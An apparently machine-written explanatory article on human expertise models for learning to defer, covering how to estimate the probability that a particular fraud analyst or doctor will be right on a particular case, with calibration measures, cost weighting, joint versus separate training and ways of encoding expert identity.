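# Human expertise models: predicting whether a given expert will be right on a given case

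## What a human expertise model is for

A human expertise model is a statistical model that estimates how likely a particular person is to answer a particular case correctly. These estimates are useful to banks and hospitals, which split decisions between software and staff. The software is typically a classifier, a machine-learning model that sorts cases into categories. Passing a case from the classifier to a person is usually called deferral, and doing it well requires some idea of which people will get which cases right.

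A bank might use a screening model to flag suspicious applications for new accounts. Each flag raises an alert, and either the classifier or one of nine fraud analysts must then accept or reject the application. The classifier can decide immediately, while the analysts need time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) uses this setup in its experiments, with application data in which 1.1% of cases are fraudulent. Its nine analysts are synthetic experts, computer-generated stand-ins whose errors follow a formula the researchers chose. In a real team, the analysts' time is scarce. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud teams facing thousands of online purchases a day and gives 5% as an example of the share that people can review.

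Some notation helps from here on. Let x stand for the features of an alert, meaning what the record holds about the application and the applicant. Let y be the true label: 1 for a fraudulent application, 0 for a legitimate one. The number j says which expert is answering, and m is the answer that expert gives. The expert is right when m = y, and the human expertise model estimates

P(m = y | x, j),

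the probability that the answer matches the truth, given the features of the case and the identity of the person. This quantity is the correctness probability.

### The classifier, the expertise model and the assignment step

Alves and colleagues use three components. The classifier estimates P(y = 1 | x), the probability that the application is fraudulent. The human expertise model takes the same features and an expert index, which identifies the analyst, and estimates the probability that this analyst will be correct. An assignment step then compares these probabilities and picks who answers.

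Suppose the classifier puts the chance of fraud at 0.30. Its answer would be "legitimate", and by its own estimate that answer has a 0.70 chance of being right. Suppose also that the human expertise model outputs 0.85 for analyst 4 and 0.65 or less for everyone else. With nothing more to consider, the alert goes to analyst 4. If analyst 4 has the day off, the classifier should keep it, because 0.70 beats 0.65. (A working system must also respect each analyst's workload and the different costs of a missed fraud and a wrongly refused customer.)

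The 0.85 is about the analyst and doesn't indicate whether the application is fraudulent. The model can produce it without predicting which answer the analyst will give. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, give a reason for not trying to imitate the expert fully. People often use information that isn't in the model's inputs, so their answers usually can't be reconstructed from x alone. It is still possible to learn which kinds of case they tend to judge better than the classifier does.

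Many systems defer to a person whenever the classifier is unsure, and this helps, but low confidence in the classifier is not evidence that the person will be accurate. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a melanoma screening model that does badly on non-pigmented melanomas. A rule based on confidence would pass these cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them than the model, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

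The same thing happens when time is short. Suppose an analyst can take only one of two alerts. On the first, the classifier and the analyst each have a 0.55 chance of being right. On the second, the classifier has a 0.80 chance and the analyst 0.97. A confidence rule sends the analyst the first alert, where the analyst is no more accurate than the classifier, and the expected number of correct decisions is 0.55 + 0.80 = 1.35. Sending the second alert instead raises it to 0.55 + 0.97 = 1.52.

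The classifier's confidence also cannot help anyone choose among a team of nine analysts, because it is one number per case and stays the same whoever is on shift. Leitão and colleagues note that fraud analysts may specialise in particular patterns of fraud, in which case the choice among them matters.

### From rejecting cases to modelling a team

The earliest work on this problem did not include an expert. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) restates the rule in modern terms. Declining carries a penalty, and the system declines whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the system answers when its most probable label has a probability above 0.8 and otherwise abstains. The penalty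 for declining is the same for every case, so the rule does not account for the possibility that whoever takes the rejected cases is excellent at some and hopeless at others.

Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed price with the losses of the person downstream, and named the result learning to defer. Let s be 1 if the system defers a case and 0 if it does not. Their training objective adds up, over all cases,

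(1 − s) × (loss of the classifier's answer) + s × (loss of the expert's answer).

Chow's approach has the same form as learning to defer, but with a constant in place of the expert's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives are equivalent when the expert's loss is constant across cases, so rejecting uncertain cases is a special case of learning to defer. Few real experts have a loss that is constant across cases. The experiments by Madras and colleagues used simulated decision-makers, including one who was strongly biased and one who was inconsistent on some subgroups.

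Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the idea a firmer theoretical basis. Their procedure learns a classifier and a deferral rule using only samples of the expert's decisions. Like Madras and colleagues, they assumed a single expert.

Meanwhile another group had begun to predict human error directly. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, a 2018 paper, showed that a model can learn from patient data which cases doctors will disagree about. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, built on this with photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar. They trained one small neural network to predict human error on each image and another to predict the diagnostic algorithm's error. They ranked the images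 by the difference between the two predictions and gave the algorithm those where its predicted advantage was largest.

In this study, doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm had a rate of about 4% when it graded every image. The best division of images between them lowered the rate to roughly 3.5%, even though doctors had a lower error probability than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images. Part of that gain came from having more doctors grade each remaining image, using the time the algorithm had freed up. Ranking images by the algorithm's own uncertainty also gave a lower error rate than either doctors or the algorithm alone, but the improvement was smaller than with the two error predictors.

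Raghu and colleagues also ranked the images by measured error rates instead of predicted ones, and performance improved significantly. That ranking used the correct answers, so no working system could match it, but the gap shows how much accuracy was lost to poor predictions of who would err.

Their human-error network fell short of a human expertise model. It was trained to predict whether the doctors who had graded an image agreed with one another, which is only a proxy for error because doctors can agree and all be wrong. It also gave the same output whichever doctor was about to look at the image, so we can call it an identity-blind model.

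Keswani and colleagues introduced a system that defers to a team of experts who differ in skill and bias. It learns how much weight to give each expert and can consult more than one on a case. They trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, and criticised Raghu and colleagues for training them separately, because a classifier trained alone does not adapt to the experts. Leitão and colleagues regard that adaptation as a weakness. They argue that a classifier specialised in the cases it keeps becomes useless on the cases it normally defers, so the system fails when analysts are unavailable and gives poor scores to analysts who want them as advice. Their argument seems stronger for a fraud team, where shifts and days off are routine.

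Leitão and colleagues also objected that methods for several experts generally required every expert's answer to every training case. If all n analysts on a team review every deferred case, the team gets through only 1/n as many cases as it would by dividing them up, and few employers will pay for that.

Alves and colleagues, from the same company as Leitão and colleagues, addressed both points in a 2024 paper. They trained the classifier separately and trained what they call a "human expertise model" on ordinary records in which each alert has one analyst's answer. A single model covers the whole team, with the expert index as an input. Their baseline used a separate model for each expert.

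Research has since moved to conditions closer to those of a working team. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lists extensions that handle experts who are new to the system, imbalanced data about the experts, and sending one case to several people. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies experts whose performance changes over time.

### Measures of a good prediction

A human expertise model predicts the probability q that an expert will be right on a given case. The outcome c, known later, is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Researchers compare q with c using a few standard measures.

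**Log loss** scores each prediction separately and then averages. The score for one answer is

−[c ln q + (1 − c) ln(1 − q)],

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. If the model outputs 0.8 and the analyst is right, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. If the analyst is wrong, it is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. An output of 0.99 followed by a wrong answer costs 4.61, and an output of 1 followed by a wrong answer costs infinity. For comparison, a model that outputs 0.5 every time scores 0.69.

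Log loss is attractive because, on average, nothing scores better than the true probabilities, so a model gains nothing by exaggerating. However, Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that single cases can dominate the total, which is a serious problem when some of the "true" labels are wrong. If a fraud case has the wrong label, an analyst's correct answer counts as an error, and log loss heavily penalizes the model for having expected the analyst to be right.

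**ROC-AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if an analyst's three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.4, the model orders five of the six right-wrong pairs correctly. It fails only on 0.6 against 0.7, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

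Halving every score in that example would not change the ROC-AUC. But the halved scores would be useless for deciding between the analyst and the classifier, because that decision requires comparing the sizes of two probabilities.

A model is **calibrated** if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, out of 100 answers to which it gave a probability of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the neural networks of their day were often poorly calibrated, with average confidence well above actual accuracy. The assignment step needs both models to be calibrated, because an overconfident classifier in the fraud team would keep alerts it should hand over, however good the human expertise model was.

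Calibration alone is not enough. If an analyst is right on 80% of alerts, a model that always outputs 0.8 for that analyst is calibrated, but it does not help decide which alerts the analyst should see. Its ROC-AUC on that analyst's answers is 0.5.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures miscalibration as a single number. The usual method is to sort predictions into bins of similar size, find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For example, suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. In the first, 40 answers have an average prediction of 0.9, and 32 of them (0.80) were right, a gap of 0.10. In the second, 60 answers have an average prediction of 0.6, and 39 of them (0.65) were right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07.

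The figure can mislead in either direction. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that it can be too low because opposite errors inside a bin can cancel. A model that rates one analyst too high and another too low may appear perfectly calibrated when their cases are pooled. Alves and colleagues calculate ECE for each expert separately and then average the results, which prevents errors for different experts from cancelling.

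Measured ECE can also be too high. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the binned estimate is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because chance alone moves the share of right answers in each bin. The effect is large when there are few records. For example, if an analyst has a 0.8 chance of being right on each of ten alerts and the model outputs 0.8 for all ten, the measured ECE will still average about 0.1.

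## The probability that this expert is right on this case

The correctness probability of expert j can also be written P(m_j = y | x), where m_j is that expert's answer. In a very large set of alerts with the same features x, some are fraudulent and some are legitimate, because the features rarely determine which. The correctness probability is the share of these alerts that analyst j would get right. It doesn't require knowing the true label of any particular alert, which is still unknown when the alert is assigned.

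### Figures that are easy to mistake for it

A bank usually has some other measure of its analysts, most often overall accuracy, which can differ widely from the probability that an analyst is right on a given case. In the account-opening data that Alves and colleagues used, 1.1% of applications are fraudulent, so a person who accepted every application would be right 98.9% of the time. On an application with a 0.9 probability of fraud, that person would have a 0.1 chance of being right.

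A confusion matrix is more informative. It records how often an expert gives each answer for each true label, for example that an analyst catches 70% of fraud and clears 80% of legitimate applications. Combining these rates with the classifier's estimate for a case gives the expert's chance of being right, but the result can be wrong if the expert's accuracy varies within a class. Suppose the classifier puts the probability of fraud at 0.7. The analyst's chance of being right comes out as 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.73, a little above the classifier's 0.70, so the alert goes to the analyst. But suppose also that the 70% is an average over two equally common kinds of fraud, stolen identities (95% caught) and accounts opened to launder money (45% caught), and that the features of this alert point to laundering. The true figure is then 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.555, and the alert should have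 stayed with the classifier. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in a method that merges a person's answer with a classifier's through a confusion matrix, because the matrix averages out variation within a class.

Predicting which answer the expert will give is a different task again. Take alerts with a 0.5 probability of fraud and two analysts. One phones the applicant and always finds out the truth. The other tosses a coin. Both reject half of these alerts, so a perfect model of their answers would output 0.5 for each of them, yet one has a correctness probability of 1 and the other of 0.5. It is possible to go from answers to correctness with the formula

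P(m_j = y | x) = Σ_k P(y = k | x) × P(m_j = k | x),

which Nalisnick and colleagues use, but only if the expert's answers are unrelated to the truth among cases with the same x. That is so for the coin. For the analyst with the phone the formula gives 0.5, which is wrong by as much as it could be.

An expert's stated confidence is hard to use for this prediction. An analyst can only state it after opening the alert, and by then the alert has been assigned. People's stated probabilities also tend to be unreliable. For example, an analyst might report being 90% sure on each of twenty alerts but get only fourteen (70%) right. Nalisnick and colleagues avoid relying on stated probabilities for this reason, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes calibration as a skill that is hard to improve with conventional training.

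An expert's agreement with their peers, which Raghu and colleagues used as a stand-in for accuracy, can be just as misleading. If every analyst misses a new kind of scam, they all agree, but the probability that any of them is right is zero. The first analyst to recognise the scam will be the only one who is right, and will disagree with the rest of the team.

### Training on right and wrong answers

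Suppose the bank has N past records. In record i, analyst j_i answered an alert with features x_i, and the outcome c_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (Some true labels never come to light, a problem for a later section.) The model that Alves and colleagues propose takes the features and the expert index and computes a score g, which can be any real number. The logistic function then turns the score into a probability, q = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Training searches for the model with the lowest average log loss:

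L = −(1/N) Σ_i [c_i ln q(x_i, j_i) + (1 − c_i) ln(1 − q(x_i, j_i))].

The analyst's actual answer appears nowhere in this formula, only whether it was right.

It takes a few lines to see why minimising L produces the correctness probability. Fix the features x and the expert j, and write a for the true value of P(m_j = y | x). Over many such records a share a of the outcomes are 1 and the rest are 0, so a model that outputs q for all of them has an average loss of

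ℓ(q) = −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q).

The derivative is

ℓ′(q) = (q − a) / [q(1 − q)].

This is negative when q is below a and positive when q is above it, so the loss falls as q rises to a and increases after that. If the analyst is right on 80% of these alerts, the average loss is 0.526 for an output of 0.7, 0.500 for 0.8, which is the minimum, and 0.545 for 0.9.

The argument assumes that training can set q freely for every combination of features and expert, and that there are plenty of records of each, so Alves and colleagues claim convergence only as the number of records grows. In real data, few alerts have identical features, and the model has to rely on records of similar alerts. Suppose it cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of alert, and the analyst is right 95% of the time on one kind and 55% on the other. The best it can do is output 0.75 for both. This raises the average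 loss, but the user cannot detect the problem from the output alone.

### Choosing who answers a single case

Suppose all errors are equally bad and using the classifier or any expert costs nothing. If the classifier answers with label k, the probability of an error is 1 − P(y = k | x), which is smallest for the most probable label. If expert j answers, it is 1 − P(m_j = y | x). The best choice is the option with the lowest error probability. The system's error rate is an average over cases, so making the best choice on each case minimizes it. Mozannar and Sontag proved this rule for one expert, and *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) extended it to a team. The extended rule defers to the expert most likely to be correct if that expert's probability of being correct is at least as high as the probability of the classifier's best label.

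An imperfect estimate does harm only when it changes the choice. The loss is then the difference between the two options' true probabilities of being right. Picking an analyst with a 0.78 chance of being right over a classifier with a 0.80 chance adds, on average, two errors per hundred such alerts, whether the analyst's chance was estimated at 0.81 or 0.99.

The rule needs the probabilities given the full x, and this is a stronger demand than calibration. Consider 100 alerts on which the classifier always has a confidence of 0.8 and the human expertise model outputs either 0.9 or 0.7 for the only analyst on duty:

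| | Classifier's confidence | Classifier right | Model's output for the analyst | Analyst right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 alerts | 0.8 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Other 50 alerts | 0.8 | 30 | 0.7 | 35 |

Both models are calibrated. The classifier gave 0.8 to all 100 alerts and was right on 80. The analyst was right on 45 of the first 50, where the predicted probability was 0.9, and on 35 of the other 50, where it was 0.7. Giving each alert to whichever has the higher probability sends the first 50 to the analyst and leaves the rest with the classifier, for a total of 45 + 30 = 75 right answers. Either one alone would have got 80. The opposite division would have got 50 + 35 = 85, because the classifier was right on all of the first 50 alerts but only 30 of the others.

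Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this danger is general for yes-or-no decisions. For any fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more agents into an answer, there are situations in which it does worse than the least accurate agent, unless it essentially always follows the same one. In the table, this happens because the classifier's 0.8 covers both alerts on which it is perfect and alerts on which it is mediocre. Nalisnick and colleagues reach a similar condition for deferral, which is that the model that decides who answers must be fine-grained enough to pick out the cases on which the person is better. This gets harder as the person's skill varies more finely from case to case. They add that a model that captured all of an expert's skill might leave little reason to keep the expert.

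### Information outside the record

An expert may have information z beyond x, the only input that the classifier and the human expertise model use. For example, an analyst can phone an applicant, and a doctor may have known a patient for years.

Without z, an expert's answers depend only on x and chance. The formula with the sum over labels then holds, and the probability that the expert is right is a weighted average of the label probabilities. This average cannot exceed the largest label probability, so the expert cannot beat a classifier that knows the true P(y | x). Deferring to the expert can still correct mistakes made by real classifiers, which are less accurate.

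The human expertise model averages over z. Suppose that on half the alerts with certain features, an analyst finds a helpful note in another system and is right 99% of the time, and that on the other half there is no note and the analyst is right 55% of the time. The probability that the analyst is right given x is then 77%. If the classifier is right on 80% of these alerts whether or not there is a note, it should keep them all. Someone who knew which alerts had notes would send only those to the analyst and reach an accuracy of (0.99 + 0.80)/2, or 89.5%. More training on x cannot close that gap. Nalisnick and colleagues show that it disappears only if knowing z would never change who should answer.

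This limits what deferral can achieve, but the estimate of 0.77 is correct given x. The remedy, if there is one, is to include in x whether the note exists.

### Training the classifier and the expertise model together

Most research on learning to defer trains one network both to classify cases and to decide which ones to pass to the expert. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly because it changes in whole-number jumps as the network changes, so researchers minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, yields the best possible decisions.

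The surrogate in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* treats deferral as one more label. With K real labels, the network computes K + 1 scores, and the softmax function turns them into positive shares s_1, …, s_K and s_defer that add up to 1. The loss on one training case is

−ln s_y − [m = y] ln s_defer,

where [m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. To see what this converges to, write a again for the correctness probability. On average the logarithm of each label's share has a weight of P(y = k | x), and the logarithm of the deferral share has a weight of a. The weights add up to 1 + a but the shares must add up to 1, so at the minimum

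s_k = P(y = k | x) / (1 + a) and s_defer = a / (1 + a).

Dividing everything by 1 + a leaves the order unchanged, so picking the largest share gives the best decision. To get the probability that the expert is correct, we have to rearrange the last equation into a = s_defer / (1 − s_defer).

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) points out that the estimated probability that the expert is right can exceed 1. An expert who is always right should have a deferral share of 1/2, but the softmax allows larger shares, and a share of 0.6 implies a probability of 1.5. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five categories and guessed on the others. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. With these values capped at 1, the expected calibration error was still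 7.58%. In a related test with a useful expert, using the deferral share itself as the estimate gave much larger errors, of 37% to 39%.

Their remedy was a one-vs-all loss, which passes each score through its own logistic function so that the scores no longer share a total. It cut the calibration error to 3.01% without reducing accuracy. The expert's part of this loss is the log loss of a human expertise model. The remedy therefore, in effect, puts a separate expertise model inside the joint method, although that model still shares most of a network with the rest of the method.

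Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, argued that the impossible estimates come from a symmetric loss, not from softmax. They proved that any surrogate of this family produces such estimates if its underlying loss is symmetric, meaning that it treats deferral as interchangeable with the real labels. Capping estimates at 1 doesn't help much, since an estimate of exactly 1 is still overconfident and nobody knows how much lower it should be. Their asymmetric version keeps softmax for the labels and gives the expert a separate bounded estimate.

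The problem is worse with several experts because, as Verma and colleagues point out, a poor estimate for one expert spreads to the rest. With J experts, the softmax version divides each share by 1 + a_1 + … + a_J. Suppose two experts have correctness probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. Their shares should be 0.333 and 0.25, leaving 0.417 for the labels, and dividing each expert's share by 0.417 recovers 0.8 and 0.6. If the network instead gives the first expert 0.45 by taking from the labels' share, only 0.30 is left for the labels. The estimate for the first expert becomes 1.5, and the estimate for the second rises from 0.60 to 0.83 even though that expert's share is still 0.25.

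The division also weakens the classifier. If nine analysts are each right 90% of the time on some alert, the divisor is 9.1. Two labels with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 then get shares of 0.088 and 0.022, so the network has to learn a difference of 0.066, where an ordinary classifier would learn one of 0.6. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) blames this flattening for a rise in error on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Going from 4 to 20 synthetic experts, who specialised in different kinds of dog, raised the system's error from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with one-vs-all, even though the extra experts should only have helped. The one-vs-all result is harder to explain by flattening, because there each label's score has its own target however many experts there are. Competition for the layers that the labels and the experts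 share may be part of the cause.

Liu and colleagues' fix, PiCCE, counts only one expert on each training case, the correct expert with the highest score at that point in training. With PiCCE, the error stayed at about 42% or slightly below for any number of experts. On MiceBone, an image dataset labelled by real people, going from two experts to eight raised the error from 15.2% to 16.7% with the softmax loss but lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with PiCCE.

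Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that PiCCE has a side effect. On every training case, it lowers the scores of the experts who were right but did not have the top score. An early lead therefore tends to grow, and the system can stop choosing a rare specialist altogether. In a synthetic test, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that both the specialist and a rival had got right.

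They also found a fault in each of the other joint losses. The original softmax loss, for example, counts a case seven times if six of eight experts got it right, so easy cases dominate the training. They propose a "decoupled" loss: the ordinary log loss for the classifier, plus a log loss for each expert on whether that expert was right. The classifier's and experts' probabilities are not normalized together. The loss is minimized by the true label probabilities and each expert's true probability of being correct. On CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 and 32 largely redundant synthetic experts, it reached about 92% accuracy each time, compared with 91% for the classifier alone, while the asymmetric softmax fell from 86% to 78% as the number of experts grew. The decoupled loss also did best with teams of 5, 10 and 20 real annotators.

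Apart from cost weights, these are the same two losses that Alves and colleagues minimise. So after six years of fixes, the joint approach is close to a classifier and a human expertise model side by side. The main practical difference is that Montreuil and colleagues assume every expert has answered every training case, leaving incomplete records to later work, whereas Alves and colleagues need only one answer per case.

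There is still a good argument for joint training when models are limited. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, an expert who is always right on the larger group, and a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary. If the classifier is trained alone, it has to fit both groups and fits neither, but if it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and do well on the smaller one. They accept that separate training also leads to the best decisions when the models are flexible enough, and expect joint training to help most when data or model capacity is scarce.

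Their own loss offers less protection in such cases than one might hope. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) explain that ordinary consistency assumes a search over all possible functions. Realizable consistency is a further property that concerns the limited set of models actually in use. It requires that if some model in the set makes no mistakes, minimising the surrogate finds one that makes none. The softmax and one-vs-all losses lack this property. Mao and colleagues construct joint losses that have it, but a model can have a good decision rule without good probability estimates. Montreuil and colleagues observe that one of these losses cannot rank one right expert above another, because it depends only on the total share given to right options, whether labels or experts. In the CIFAR-10 test, the classifier trained with this loss did no better than chance.

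Separate training looks like the safer default for someone who wants the correctness probabilities themselves. It also keeps the classifier usable when analysts are away, which was Leitão and colleagues' concern. The case for joint training is strongest when the classifier is small and the experts are always available.

### Weighting errors by their cost

So far every error has counted the same. In fraud work, missing a fraud usually costs more than refusing a legitimate customer (a false alarm). Alves and colleagues count a false alarm as 0.057 of a miss. They derived this ratio from the usual target for their dataset, catching as much fraud as possible while flagging 5% of legitimate applications.

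They bring costs in by multiplying each record's log loss by a weight w, here 1 for a fraudulent application and 0.057 for a legitimate one. The derivation above goes through as before, except that the minimum is now at

(average of w × c) / (average of w),

with both averages taken over cases with features x, and c counting expert j's right answers as before. In words, it is the share of the total weight that falls on cases the expert gets right.

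Take an alert with a 0.1 probability of fraud. Among alerts with these features, analyst A catches 70% of fraud and clears 80% of legitimate applications. Analyst B catches 40% and clears 95%. The ordinary correctness probabilities are

A: 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.79
B: 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.895.

B looks clearly better. With weights, the legitimate applications count for 0.9 × 0.057 = 0.0513 and the total weight is 0.1513:

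A: (0.1 × 0.70 + 0.0513 × 0.80) / 0.1513 = 0.73
B: (0.1 × 0.40 + 0.0513 × 0.95) / 0.1513 = 0.59.

The ranking has reversed. The classifier needs the same weights if the comparison is to be fair, and it has two possible answers of its own. Here are all four options for 1,000 such alerts, with the cost measured in missed frauds:

| Option | Unweighted value | Weighted value | Missed frauds | False alarms | Total cost |
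|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts | 0.90 | 0.34 | 100 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Analyst B | 0.895 | 0.59 | 60 | 45 | 62.6 |
| Classifier rejects | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0 | 900 | 51.3 |
| Analyst A | 0.79 | 0.73 | 30 | 180 | 40.3 |

A system that compared the unweighted values would let the classifier accept all of these applications, which is the most expensive of the four options. The weighted values rank the options in exact order of cost.

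The probability that analyst A will be right is still 0.79. The weighted 0.73 is what that probability would be in an imaginary population where fraud makes up 0.1/0.1513, or 66%, of such alerts, so showing it to a manager as A's expected accuracy would be a mistake. Anyone checking the calibration of a weighted model has to weight the test records in the same way, or a good model will appear badly calibrated.

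The weights build one cost ratio into the model, and the choice of analyst can depend on that ratio. In this example, A is the better choice as long as a false alarm costs less than about 0.22 times as much as a miss. Alves and colleagues also ran their experiments with ratios five times smaller and five times larger than 0.057, and at the larger one, 0.285, B would be the better choice. A bank that revises its costs therefore has to retrain the model. Weighting also makes each fraudulent record count as much as about 17 legitimate ones, so when fraud is rare, a few fraudulent records can largely determine the model's estimate for an analyst.

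Dividing by the average weight does not change how people rank for a single alert, because the divisor is the same for everyone. But the divisor differs between alerts, so it can affect who is assigned to which alert when many alerts share the same analysts.

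## Telling the model who the expert is

The correctness probability P(m = y | x, j) depends on which expert j answers. A human expertise model can leave out the expert's identity and estimate how the average team member would do. Another option is to use a separate model for each expert. Alves and colleagues chose a pooled model, which covers the whole team and takes the expert as one of its inputs.

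### Three designs

An identity-blind model estimates an average over everyone who might answer. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, write it as

P(m = y | x) = ∫ P(m = y | x, e) P(e) de,

where e stands for an expert and P(e) for the chance that this expert is the one on duty. For nine analysts who are equally likely to answer, the integral is the mean of their nine correctness probabilities.

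Tailor and colleagues use a small simulation to show how this can fail. The cases fall into three clusters. A classifier can get every case right in two, but can only guess in the third, where the labels split evenly. Three synthetic experts are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time on all cases. Their average is 58.7%, which beats the classifier's 50% on the third cluster, so the best identity-blind rule would defer that whole cluster whoever was on duty. With the worst expert on duty, accuracy there would fall from 50% to 1%. The identity-blind system they trained deferred part of the cluster, which was too much for the worst expert and too little for the best.

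The average is good enough when the experts are much alike. It is also the right quantity when nobody can tell who will pick up the case, as with a shared queue. But ordinary records, with one answer per case, give a weighted average:

Σ_j P(j | x) × P(m_j = y | x),

where P(j | x) is the share of cases like x that expert j usually takes. If one specialist handles nearly all the laundering alerts, the model's output for those alerts is close to the specialist's accuracy, and probably too high for anyone standing in.

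With one model per expert, each analyst has a separate scoring function g_j(x), trained only on that analyst's records, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability. Alves and colleagues built their baseline this way, with about 2,900 records per analyst. A bank can add or replace one of these models without changing the others. But no model learns from another analyst's records. If eight analysts have trouble with a new type of forged document, the ninth analyst's model won't reflect this until that analyst has reviewed enough of those documents too.

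A pooled model uses one scoring function g(x, j) for all analysts. If g is flexible enough, it can apply a different formula for each analyst j and so reproduce any nine separate models. It can also ignore j, which makes the model identity-blind. With unlimited records, a flexible pooled model and a set of flexible separate models would give the same probabilities. They differ when records are scarce, because a pooled model can use one analyst's records to improve its estimates for another. The next section discusses how much it should do so.

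### Ways to enter the index

The expert index identifies each analyst by an arbitrary number. If a linear model treated it as a quantity, the scores would have to rise or fall in equal steps from analyst 1 to analyst 9. The usual remedy is one-hot encoding, which gives the model nine extra inputs, one per analyst, with a 1 for whoever is answering and a 0 for the others.

In the simplest pooled model, these inputs add a constant to the score:

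g(x, j) = a_j + b·x.

Here b·x is a weighted sum of the features, with the same weights for every expert. Since g is the logarithm of the odds of being right, a_j raises or lowers expert j's log-odds by a fixed amount.

The index can also interact with the features, so that each expert has separate weights:

g(x, j) = a_j + b_j·x.

*Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2013) uses this form. It gives the example of radiologists, who all find blurry images difficult, but some more than others. A separate weight on blur for each radiologist can express that difference. However, this form has many more weights to learn. With nine analysts and 30 features, the added constant needs 9 + 30 = 39 weights, while the full interaction needs 9 × 31 = 279. Unless the weights of different experts are linked in some way, the full interaction is equivalent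 to a separate model for each expert.

Decision trees handle the index differently. Alves and colleagues used LightGBM, a program that builds many small trees and adds up their outputs. One tree might first split alerts by whether they point to money laundering, then split the laundering alerts by whether the analyst is number 2 or 7. It could add 0.8 to the score for those two analysts and subtract 0.3 for everyone else. On other alerts, the same tree doesn't have to distinguish between analysts. The software should treat the index as a category. If it treats the index as a number, a single split can separate analysts 1–4 from 5–9, but it can't pick out 2 and 7.

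Neural networks usually give each expert a learned vector, a short list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. *You Are What You Annotate*, a 2023 paper on people who label data, keeps these vectors as the rows of a matrix, one row per person. A simple way to use them is

g(x, j) = a_j + b·x + v_j·u(x),

where v_j is the expert's vector and u(x) is a vector of the same length that the model computes from the case. The score goes up when the two vectors match. Herde, Huseljic and Sick (2023), in *Multi-annotator Deep Learning*, use 16 numbers for the person and 16 for the case, and a layer that multiplies each number in one vector by each number in the other.

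*Learning from Imperfect Annotations* (2020) explains that one-hot inputs make any two people equally different, whereas learned vectors can be similar for people who make similar mistakes, which in effect clusters them. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) had already described each person by several variables, for competence, expertise and bias, so that groups with different skills could emerge from the data. Vectors also need fewer parameters when the team is large. For 100 analysts and 30 features, full interaction takes 3,100 parameters, while two-number vectors take 390 if u(x) is a weighted sum of the features.

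The vectors normally start out random. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) describes an alternative for people who label texts as positive or negative. The method averages the numerical representations of all the texts a person labelled positive, does the same for the negative ones, and joins the two averages to make that person's starting vector. This is meant to improve training by starting from a vector that already reflects the person's record.

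### The limit of an added constant

An added constant can show who is better overall but never who is better on a particular case. To see why, take any two experts j and k and subtract their scores:

g(x, j) − g(x, k) = (a_j + b·x) − (a_k + b·x) = a_j − a_k.

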